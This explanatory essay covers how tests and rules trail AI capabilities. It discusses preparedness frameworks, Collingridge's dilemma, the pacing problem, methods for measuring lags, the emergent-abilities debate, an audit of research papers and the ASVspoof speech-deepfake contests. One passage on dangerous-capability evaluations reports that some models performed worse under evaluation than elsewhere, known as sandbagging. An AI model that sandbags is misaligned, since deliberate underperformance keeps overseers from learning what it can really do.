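# How far evaluations and policy lag behind new AI capabilities

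## What capabilities, evaluations and policy responses are

A capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as writing a working program or imitating a voice. An evaluation is a test of an AI system or what it produces. A policy response is a rule or public commitment that a government or company makes because of what AI systems can do. The three seldom appear at the same time. In an invented example, a company releases a program in January that can copy anyone's handwriting from one photographed page, and forged letters turn up within weeks. In October, a university group publishes software that recognises the forgeries, which it trained on pages from the program. Legislators hold hearings the next year, and their ban on machine-forged handwriting takes effect three years after the program's release. By then, two newer programs are on the market, and the university's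 software misses most of what they write.

In this story, the test came nine months after the ability and the law came 36 months after it. But the nine months apply only to the first program, and the 36 months depend on which of the law's dates is counted. Legislators propose a law, adopt it and bring it into force on different days, and the practical detail may come later still. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts worked on, gives a real example. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) comply with it appeared only in 2025.

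### Three kinds of evaluation

A *capability benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what AI systems can do. For the handwriting program, it might consist of samples from 500 people and a panel that marks each imitation out of ten. Anyone can compare the resulting score with another program's, but it doesn't help a bank clerk tell whether a cheque is genuine.

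The clerk needs a *detector*, a program that judges whether a person or a machine made a given item. A detector examines only the output, so it can work without access to the system behind it. A detector trained on one program's pages may fail on another's. Bengio and colleagues warn that detectors may be unreliable and that their performance varies between kinds of media. Developers can help by building a hidden mark, or watermark, into whatever their systems generate, though other people can remove or forge it.

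A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a system could cause serious harm or help someone to cause it. The evaluators might ask twenty people with no experience of forgery to use the handwriting program to get a false will past a solicitor, and compare their success with that of twenty similar people who have only pens. Without the second group, they would not know how much harm the program adds to what people could already do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, includes designing new biochemical weapons and persuading a person to commit a crime among the abilities to look for. It recommends that developers test during training and again straight afterwards. The method it describes is fairly rough. Evaluators define an unwanted behaviour, then try to draw it out of the model by red-teaming (attacking the system as an adversary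 would) and other improvised techniques.

Such a search can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. The evaluators may have had too little time or access, or used the wrong prompt. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

The three kinds of test can lag behind the same technology by quite different amounts. A benchmark requires only tasks and a way to mark them, so researchers sometimes write one before any system can pass it. Detector makers usually have to wait for samples of the technology's output. Designers of dangerous-capability evaluations need an account of how the harm would occur and experts in the field to judge the results. Some of these evaluations are also hazardous to run. Bengio and colleagues point out that checking for certain dangers may mean prompting a model to carry out parts of weapons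 development.

In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* observed that most evaluation suites measured general capabilities rather than specific risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quoted a developer that still found few public benchmarks aimed directly at the risks of the most advanced models and suggested repurposing or combining existing ones. One candidate was MBPP, a set of programming exercises that measures whether a model can write code. It would need adapting to show whether a model writes malicious code.

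Tests of hacking skill exist, but their makers struggle to keep them hard enough. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that leading models were becoming too capable for these benchmarks. The report came about three weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards.

A test can also be available on time but measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". One of their examples is a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The date a test first exists can therefore be earlier than the date anyone could have known about a problem.

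### Preparedness frameworks

A preparedness framework is a developer's written policy on what it will do when its models reach certain levels of ability. OpenAI uses the name for its own document; a common general term is Frontier AI Safety Framework. Most of these frameworks center on if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give a novice meaningful help in making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, then the developer will tighten security, control how it deploys the model, and monitor use in real time.

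The "if" half is a capability threshold, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a capability, fixed in advance, at which extra safety measures become necessary. A developer could in principle set the threshold in terms of risk instead, such as the expected number of deaths. But evaluators can measure what a model does more easily than they can estimate the resulting harm, which depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Three companies had published such policies when that paper appeared. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

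All of this assumes that a test is ready when the model is. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March, but no test can show it until September. For six months the "if" is true, but the developer has no test result to act on. It may release the model with ordinary safeguards and learn in September that they were too weak, or it may apply the stronger safeguards without evidence that the model needs them.

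In 2025, several developers strengthened the safeguards on new models as a precaution. They announced either that a model had triggered an early warning or that they could not rule out that further tests would put it over a threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, but enforcement against misuse can also obstruct useful safety research.

Some frameworks include a buffer by setting a warning level somewhat below the threshold, so that a model that improves between two rounds of testing does not cross the threshold unnoticed. The buffer's required width depends on how fast the ability grows and how often the developer tests, and the published frameworks differ on both the buffer and the testing frequency. Late tests do the most damage when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can run, because nobody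 can recall those copies, whatever a later test reveals.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for governments, in which planners name observable triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and reassess their plans when one occurs. They add that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

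### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry that knowledge comes too late to act on is older than these frameworks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge wrote that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. He argued that these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify changing it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

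Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the passage and retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 engineers and officials could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but change is hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the early ignorance arises partly because a technology's effects become evident only as people turn it into products, deploy them and scale them up. Change becomes hard later because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

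Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that this advice still depends on prediction. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, and to know how much to spend, a developer has to estimate how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy denies that people must choose between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, because most technologies lie somewhere in between. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car.

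*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and the power to act, and questions all three for present-day research. Much science now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate that purpose before a product exists. Liebert and Schmidt also note that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

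A good evaluation provides some knowledge about an AI system while change is still easy, but only if the evaluation exists before the system is widely adopted.

Collingridge advised keeping options open. On that view, a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than relying on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite his dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including this advice. AI fits the advice poorly in one respect, because a small number of models now underlies applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to Bengio and colleagues, and fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the services that depend on the model.

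### The pacing problem

The "pacing problem" concerns the speed of law itself, whereas Collingridge's difficulty would remain even if parliaments could legislate overnight. The phrase is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In one chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that the gap between technology and law is widening because computing power and DNA sequencing had improved exponentially for years while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react. As a result, some problems are covered by outdated rules and others by none.

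Marchant gives an example of a misfit from American air-pollution law. Congress tied the requirements for meeting ozone limits to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Once the agency does so, enforcing the requirements as written becomes absurd.

Some AI rules have a comparable weakness. They base a developer's duties on how much computing power it used to train a model, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now make a model more capable by applying more computing power when people use it. A model can therefore improve without any increase in the training computing power that the rules measure.

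In the introduction to the Marchant and colleagues volume, Andrew Askland argues against the proposal that lawmakers leave a technology alone until it is close to use, apart from obvious matters such as experiments on people. Officials who start late must learn everything at once, and may delay a useful product while they do. Askland also makes a point close to Collingridge's entrenchment, that a technology can become "locked in" with the systems around it, after which a better design may be obvious but out of reach.

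Marchant's remedies in 2011 included faster rule-making, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, compulsory periodic reviews, regulation by broad principles, and self-regulation. Marchant's later essay on AI, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, defends "soft law", meaning standards and commitments that no court enforces directly, as perhaps "the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Preparedness frameworks are largely soft law in this sense, and a company can update or weaken one in weeks.

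*UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) describes a United Nations panel's call for better safeguards in July 2026. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

Slow legislation and late evidence need different remedies, because a parliament that could act within a week would still need to know what to forbid, and even a perfect test would not shorten a three-year legislative process. In practice the delays add up, because officials often wait for evidence before they begin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the survey that Bengio chairs, called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if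 capabilities improve suddenly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that early precautions are more likely to be counterproductive, but rejects waiting for conclusive proof where the harm would be severe. It also expects no large jumps in ability as long as the inputs to AI development grow continuously, although the overall pace may quicken. If that is right, there will usually be some warning of dangerous abilities, but only people already running a suitable test will see it.

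This raises the questions of whether the delays between a capability, the tests for it and the rules about it are getting shorter, and what those delays mean for preparedness frameworks, in which developers promise to act based on tests that may not yet exist. Neither Collingridge's dilemma nor the pacing problem includes an estimate of the delay in months. Measuring the delay for AI first requires deciding the date on which a capability arrived.

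## How the dates are fixed and the lags calculated

An AI capability can have several arrival dates: when researchers show that a system can do something, when a company later lets the public try it, and when it becomes cheap enough for people to use casually. These dates can be years apart, so a lag means little without the dates used to calculate it.

### The dates and the formulas

The *capability date* can be any of three days:

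- the first demonstration, when someone publicly shows a system with the ability
- public access, when people outside the developer can first use such a system
- cheap use, when an ordinary user can first afford to run it at will

A test has two dates. The *evaluation date* is the day a public test or detector for that kind of ability first exists. The *coverage date* is the day such a test or detector first includes the new generation of systems. A rule has three *policy dates*: its proposal, its adoption and the day it takes effect. The lags are simple differences:

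nominal lag = evaluation date − capability date

effective lag = coverage date − capability date

policy lag = policy date − capability date

A negative nominal lag means that the test came first.

Here is a fuller history of the invented handwriting program. A laboratory first demonstrates machine-copied handwriting in October 2030. A company releases its program in January 2032, and the university group publishes its detector in October 2032. In April 2033 a phone app starts offering the same thing for pennies a page. Legislators propose their ban in September 2033 and adopt it in June 2034, and it takes effect in January 2035.

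| Capability date | Months to detector | Months to proposal | Months to adoption | Months to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration (October 2030) | 24 | 35 | 44 | 51 |
| Public access (January 2032) | 9 | 20 | 29 | 36 |
| Cheap use (April 2033) | −6 | 5 | 14 | 21 |

Every number in the table is correct, and the same numbers could support a critic's claim that the detector came two years late or the university's claim that it came six months before forgery was cheap.

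Suppose a rival releases a better program in March 2034. A detector for forged handwriting has existed since October 2032, so the nominal lag for the new program is minus 17 months. But the detector misses most of the new program's pages until the university retrains it in July 2035. The effective lag, the only one that would matter to a bank clerk, is therefore 16 months.

The date of public access is usually the right starting point for measuring a detector's lag, because the general public can't produce fakes before then. The date of the first demonstration is the one to use for measuring how much warning people had. The date when use became cheap matters most for mass misuse, but it is the least firm of the three because it depends on what counts as cheap.

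A test's date is the day its makers publish it, and a paper's date is the day it is first posted publicly, which can be many months before a journal prints it. The lag is uncertain by a few weeks if a source gives only the month, and by up to a year in either direction if the sources for both dates give only the year.

### Abilities that nobody has seen yet

A public demonstration gives only the latest possible date for a capability. The developer may have had a working system for months beforehand, and outsiders usually can't check. If so, a lag measured from the demonstration is too short by an unknown amount. If developers become more secretive over the years, lags measured this way will appear to shrink even if test makers are no faster.

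People also discover abilities in models that have been public for some time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists one such case, which it credits to another 2022 paper. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, can solve some reasoning problems without worked examples if the user asks it to work through the steps. This ability may have gone undocumented for up to two years, or for less time if it first appeared in one of the retrained versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in the meantime. In such cases, the model's release is the earliest possible capability date, and the discovery is the first demonstration.

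In AI evaluation, *elicitation* means getting a model to perform at its best. It includes the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, how long it may reason, and the scaffolding, which is software that lets the model work through a task in many steps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation changed performance on some tasks more than a newer model version did.

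Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate how much a weak setup could lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, ending at a hypothetical low of 9.9%. The estimate is more an illustration than a measurement, because only three of the nine steps use direct comparisons on the benchmark, and those three also switch to an older model. Still, a test with a poor setup can easily miss an ability, which then gets a later date, when someone tests for it with more effort.

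### The dispute over emergent abilities

Abilities that don't grow steadily are harder to date, because evaluators can't watch them develop. Wei and colleagues collected evidence that some abilities follow this pattern. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump only at 68 billion.

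Another of their cases has a clear negative lag. Word in Context, a benchmark from 2019, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when the prompt contained a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault, but in 2022 Google's much larger PaLM beat chance with a broadly similar design. The test therefore came about three years before models that learn the task only from the prompt could beat chance on it.

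Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps can come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and the probability rises smoothly as models grow. If the answer has *L* digits and the errors are independent, then the model gets the whole answer right with probability

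accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

while the expected number of wrong digits is

errors ≈ *L* × (1 − *p*).

For a five-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 takes accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The expected number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. A researcher who counts only perfect answers would see almost no ability in the weakest model, even though it gets half the digits right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model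 puts the most probability on the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared too.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form of the argument. If a hidden score rises with the logarithm of model size, and the benchmark records only whether that score is above a pass mark, the recorded result flips from fail to pass at one size even though the hidden score rises gradually.

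Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2022, when they noted that a model's prediction error falls while its accuracy is still near chance. But they thought partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit.

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object to the Brier score because a model can improve on it without learning anything about the question. On a four-option quiz, a model that gives every option 25% gets a better Brier score than one that always bets everything on option A, though neither can identify the right answer. They instead compare models by pre-training loss, the error in predicting text during the main phase of training, and find that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a certain point.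 They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point for training, and repeated this at different sizes. On some tasks the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and larger models were more likely to do well. A researcher who trains only one model of each size can therefore see a sudden jump in performance even when the odds of doing well change gradually. The split remained under continuous metrics, so scoring can't fully explain it.

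Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five model sizes, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random seed. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. At the two largest sizes every run learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Because the researchers could test only the saved copies, they dated the ability to the midpoint between the last copy that failed and the first that succeeded. Evaluators of commercial models have the same problem with much longer gaps, since they see only the versions a company releases.

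An ability that appears abruptly may still be preceded by some warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 identical small models with different seeds and watched for an internal component known to form before the ability to copy patterns. The models formed the component in almost the same order as they gained the ability, and it gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. The training loss predicted this order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. The method needs a known precursor, and that precursor can give false alarms. When Howe changed the training data so that the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not form. Combining it with a second signal removed the false alarms.

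I'd be wary of reading the dispute as a choice between real and fake jumps.

A sum with four digits right out of five is useless to someone who needs a correct total, so the strict score gives the useful date for that person. Someone who wants advance warning needs the finer score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability that grows smoothly under a finer metric should still count as emergent. To date an ability, it is enough to choose the pass mark before looking at the results and use the same one for every model.

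### Missing and unfinished cases

Even accurate dates can give a misleading average if the list of cases is skewed. A capability that never got a test has no evaluation date, so it drops out of any average of completed lags. If test makers built tests for four capabilities within a year and ignored six others, the average would be under a year even though most of the capabilities had no test.

Famous cases are also easier to find, which could bias the measured lag in either direction. A widely publicised capability attracts researchers, who may produce a test sooner than usual, but some cases become famous because nobody had a test when the harm occurred. The best protection is to list the capabilities first, using a rule that doesn't depend on whether a test exists, and then search for the tests.

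A plot of only completed lags will show them shrinking towards the present even if nothing has changed, because recent abilities haven't had time to show long ones. For abilities that reached the public in January 2026, any lag completed by December 2026 is at most 11 months, while an ability from 2018 has had time to show a lag of eight years.

Survival analysis handles cases that are still unfinished when a study ends, which are called *censored*. In medical studies, for example, some patients are still alive at the end. Statisticians know that such a patient survived for at least, say, 24 months, and they use that information instead of excluding the patient.

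Suppose there are six capabilities. Three got tests after 6, 10 and 18 months. The other three still have none after 8, 12 and 24 months. The median of the completed lags is 10 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method, instead updates the share still waiting each time a test appears:

- At 6 months, one of six cases gets a test, so the share still waiting is 5/6, or 83%.
- One case drops out of view at 8 months. At 10 months, one of the remaining four gets a test, so the share is 83% × 3/4, or about 63%.
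- Another drops out at 12 months. At 18 months, one of the remaining two gets a test, so the share is 63% × 1/2, or about 31%.

The share first falls below half at 18 months, which is the estimated median lag. Including the unfinished cases nearly doubles it.

The method assumes that cases still under observation resemble those no longer observed. This assumption fails if newer capabilities get tests faster than older ones, so a study of trends has to analyze capabilities from different periods separately. The method also misses any capability left off the list. Tests that came before the capability need a separate count because the waiting time starts at the capability date.

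It is also hard to tell a late test from one that will never come. Howe faced this problem with training runs and distinguished those that would have gained the ability with more training from those that never could. An experimenter can use simulated training data to deliberately create runs that can never gain the ability. Nobody can do the same with the history of AI tests, so a long unfinished case remains ambiguous.

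### Measuring lags in capability instead of months

Calendar time may be the wrong unit for measuring lag. A detector that is a year behind has missed little if the technology barely changed that year, but a lot if three generations of systems came out. A measure based on release dates also doesn't distinguish between models released on the same day, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the less capable Claude 3 Sonnet.

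One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, rather as an IQ test combines many kinds of question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

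score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores together. Two models need not have taken the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models link them.

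Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary zero and point size by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete half the time.

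The index is an imperfect measure, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Whether ten points mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Developers can inflate their models' scores by training for particular benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. Programs that only clone voices or generate images don't take these benchmarks, so months remain the practical unit for measuring their lags.

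### The *Frontier Lag* audit

Gringras and Salahshoor used the ECI to measure how far academic studies of language models lag behind the technology. They posted the audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work from January 2022 to the start of April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. A language model sorted these and kept 18,574 that tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning or another field.

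For each paper, the study subtracted the ECI of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran the test. Among the 12,668 papers for which this gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap represents roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. A separate study of 11,628 medical papers, by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, measured the delay in calendar time and found that it was also growing.

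The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.83. The difference is, as expected, close to what the frontier gained in a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. Those papers may be unusual, since medical researchers give dates far more often than coding researchers do. The gap stayed positive under every assumption, but the estimate of about ten months is much less certain than it looks.

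Model names caused similar trouble. Many papers name the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counts as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median to 9.01.

One of the audit's tests also shows how a selection rule can decide a result in advance. The test measured how far the tested model trailed a better model from the same family, but included only papers for which a better one existed, so the gap could never be zero or negative. The two models also had to be released within 90 days of each other. In most of the qualifying papers, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the audit's dates. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, which excludes those papers and cuts the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

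The sample is also incomplete. A check of two large topic areas suggested that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers, and full text was available for only a quarter of the papers included. Human coders checked a small sample of the language model's classifications.

The audit's gap is closer to an effective lag than to a nominal one, because tests for these tasks exist but researchers often run them on older systems. Readers may not notice, since an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies on newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change, and they note that findings from older models aren't necessarily wrong.

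## Synthetic speech

Synthetic speech was good enough for widespread commercial use long before listeners were likely to mistake it for a person. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, distinguishes two main techniques. *Text-to-speech* turns written words into audio, while *voice conversion* changes a recording of one speaker so that the same words are heard in another speaker's voice. Either can imitate a particular person from a fairly small sample of speech, which is commonly called voice cloning. King regards most of the field's progress as steady, but calls the latest gains in naturalness a step change because synthetic speech may now deceive listeners.

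### From WaveNet to cheap cloning

Older text-to-speech programs joined snippets of recorded speech or computed the sound from settings that experts had designed. In September 2016 the AI laboratory DeepMind published WaveNet, a neural network that generates the sound wave directly, thousands of points per second. In tests reported in the WaveNet paper by van den Oord and colleagues, listeners scored the naturalness of speech from 1 to 5. For US English, WaveNet averaged 4.21, compared with 3.86 for the better of two older methods and 4.55 for recordings of a person.

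Google's Tacotron 2 followed in December 2017. One network converts text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. A modified WaveNet then serves as the *vocoder*, the component that turns the spectrogram into sound. Shen and colleagues reported a naturalness score of 4.53 for Tacotron 2 and 4.58 for professional recordings, a much smaller gap than the 0.34 points in DeepMind's test fifteen months earlier. The raters weren't trying to spot fakes, so the near-tie doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference.

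In those tests, each system had learned one voice from many hours of recordings. In June 2018 Jia and colleagues, also at Google, showed how to clone voices that were not in the training data. They trained one network to tell speakers apart, then fed its numerical summary of a new voice into a speech generator. The summary required only a few seconds of audio.

Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, needed about three seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice. It works much like the language model behind a chatbot. A codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the sample into a sequence of codes, and the model continues the sequence in the same voice. Microsoft didn't release VALL-E, but later that month the start-up ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public, with paid plans from a few dollars a month. Programmers already had free tools such as YourTTS, from 2022. The first demonstration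 of three-second cloning therefore dates to January 2023, as does cheap use of voice cloning in general, on a loose definition of cheap.

### How a speech detector works

The developer of a detector starts with a set of recordings of people talking and a set of machine-made clips. Each clip goes into a neural network as a spectrogram or as the raw sound wave. The developer adjusts the network until it gives high scores to genuine clips and low scores to fakes. Many teams train several networks and average their scores. Whoever uses the detector then picks a threshold and treats every clip that scores below it as fake.

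A stricter threshold catches more fakes but flags more genuine clips. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine clips it flags. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. A detector can do worse than guessing if the cues it learned to associate with fakes are more common in the genuine clips of a new set of recordings.

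Even a low EER can mean many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 calls, of which 50 are fake, and its detector has an EER of 2.59%, the best score in the 2024 contest described below. The detector catches about 49 of the fakes, but it also flags about 25 genuine customers, so about a third of its alarms are false.

To find out whether a detector generalizes, testers leave the output of some speech generators out of its training data and use it only in the test. This is the most important feature of the design, because someone who wants to deceive a bank can use a generator released last week.

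### A contest that came before the technology

The main public tests of speech detectors are the ASVspoof contests. Automatic speaker verification (ASV) is software that checks a caller's identity by voice, and spoofing means fooling it. According to the organisers, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), researchers in 2013 had no standard data or scoring rules for spoofing. They issued a plan in December 2014 and presented the first contest at a conference in September 2015.

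Sixteen teams took part. The fakes came from ten speech synthesis and voice conversion programs, and the teams could train on fakes from five of them. The entry that did best on the other five had an equal error rate of 2% on those and 0.5% on the five available for training. Wu and colleagues concluded that the problem was "far from being solved".

WaveNet, which generates speech with a neural network, came out in 2016. ASVspoof, the field's leading contest, could first have included it in 2017, but that year it tested only replay attacks, in which an attacker secretly records a real person and plays the recording back.

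That changed with the 2019 edition, whose results Todisco, Wang and colleagues posted in April in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). The organisers used 17 generators and kept 11 of them out of the training data. The paper describing the database, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), lists WaveNet and Tacotron 2 among the technologies behind the fakes. Listeners could not tell the best fakes from real speech. The winning team still reached an equal error rate of 0.22%. The runner-up had 1.86%, and the better of the organisers' two simple baseline detectors had 8.09%.

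The nominal lag for neural speech is therefore minus 12 months, because the contest was in September 2015 and WaveNet was first demonstrated in September 2016. Counting from the plan instead makes it minus 21 months. The effective lag is 31 months, from WaveNet's first demonstration to April 2019.

A suitable test existed a year before the technology appeared, but the test didn't include it until 31 months afterward. Much of that delay came from the contest's schedule, since it ran every two years and devoted one round to replayed recordings. The technical obstacle can't have been great if the first winner tested on neural fakes caught nearly all of them. The 31 months apply only to this public contest, and a laboratory may have tried its own detector on WaveNet speech sooner.

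Newer methods were tested sooner after they appeared. One of the 2019 generators used a network trained to recognise speakers, an approach that Jia and colleagues had demonstrated ten months earlier. Todisco and colleagues found that its fakes were among the harder ones to detect and that they also fooled the speaker verification software. They concluded that better voice recognition can help people build better fakes.

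### The 2021 and 2024 contests

In 2021 the organisers added a task for detecting fakes posted online, with clips from more than 100 generators and the kinds of compression that websites apply. They released no new training data, so teams had to rely on the 2019 set. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organisers' first summary, reports that the best EER fell from 11.6% to 0.10% during a six-week practice phase but was 15.6% on the final test.

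*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) investigated what had gone wrong by rescoring the winning entry on different combinations of genuine and fake clips. When the genuine clips came from the same collection as the training data, the entry's EER was 0.60%, even though the fakes came from sources absent from that data. When the genuine clips came from an unfamiliar collection, the EER rose to as much as 23.39%. The entry's main problem seems to have been that it mistook recordings of unfamiliar real people for fakes.

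Silence was another problem, because the genuine recordings often began and ended with a long pause that the text-to-speech programs didn't reproduce. When Liu and colleagues cut the silent parts out of a hidden set of clips, the ten best entries did markedly worse, especially on text-to-speech. Some of the detectors' earlier success had depended on how a recording started.

For the next edition, ASVspoof 5, the organisers replaced the studio recordings with audiobook readings by about 2,000 volunteers. They also asked outside experts to build the attacks, and let them tune their programs against stand-in detectors. The work took two and a half years and involved 18 teams, according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025). A test that takes so long to build will always be somewhat out of date. The paper warns that even a detector trained a few months ago may fail on newer technology.

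The results came out in August 2024. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that two detector designs that had done well in earlier years had EERs of 29% and 36% after being retrained on the new data. The best entry that used only the official training data reached 8.61%. Teams in a second division could also use outside data and large speech models that others had trained on big collections of recordings, and the best entry in that division reached 2.59%.

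That second winner also shows a weakness of the EER as a measure. Scorers find the right threshold by looking at the answers, which no bank can do. The organisers therefore also scored every entry at a threshold fixed in advance, with the formula

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine clips flagged) + (share of fakes accepted).

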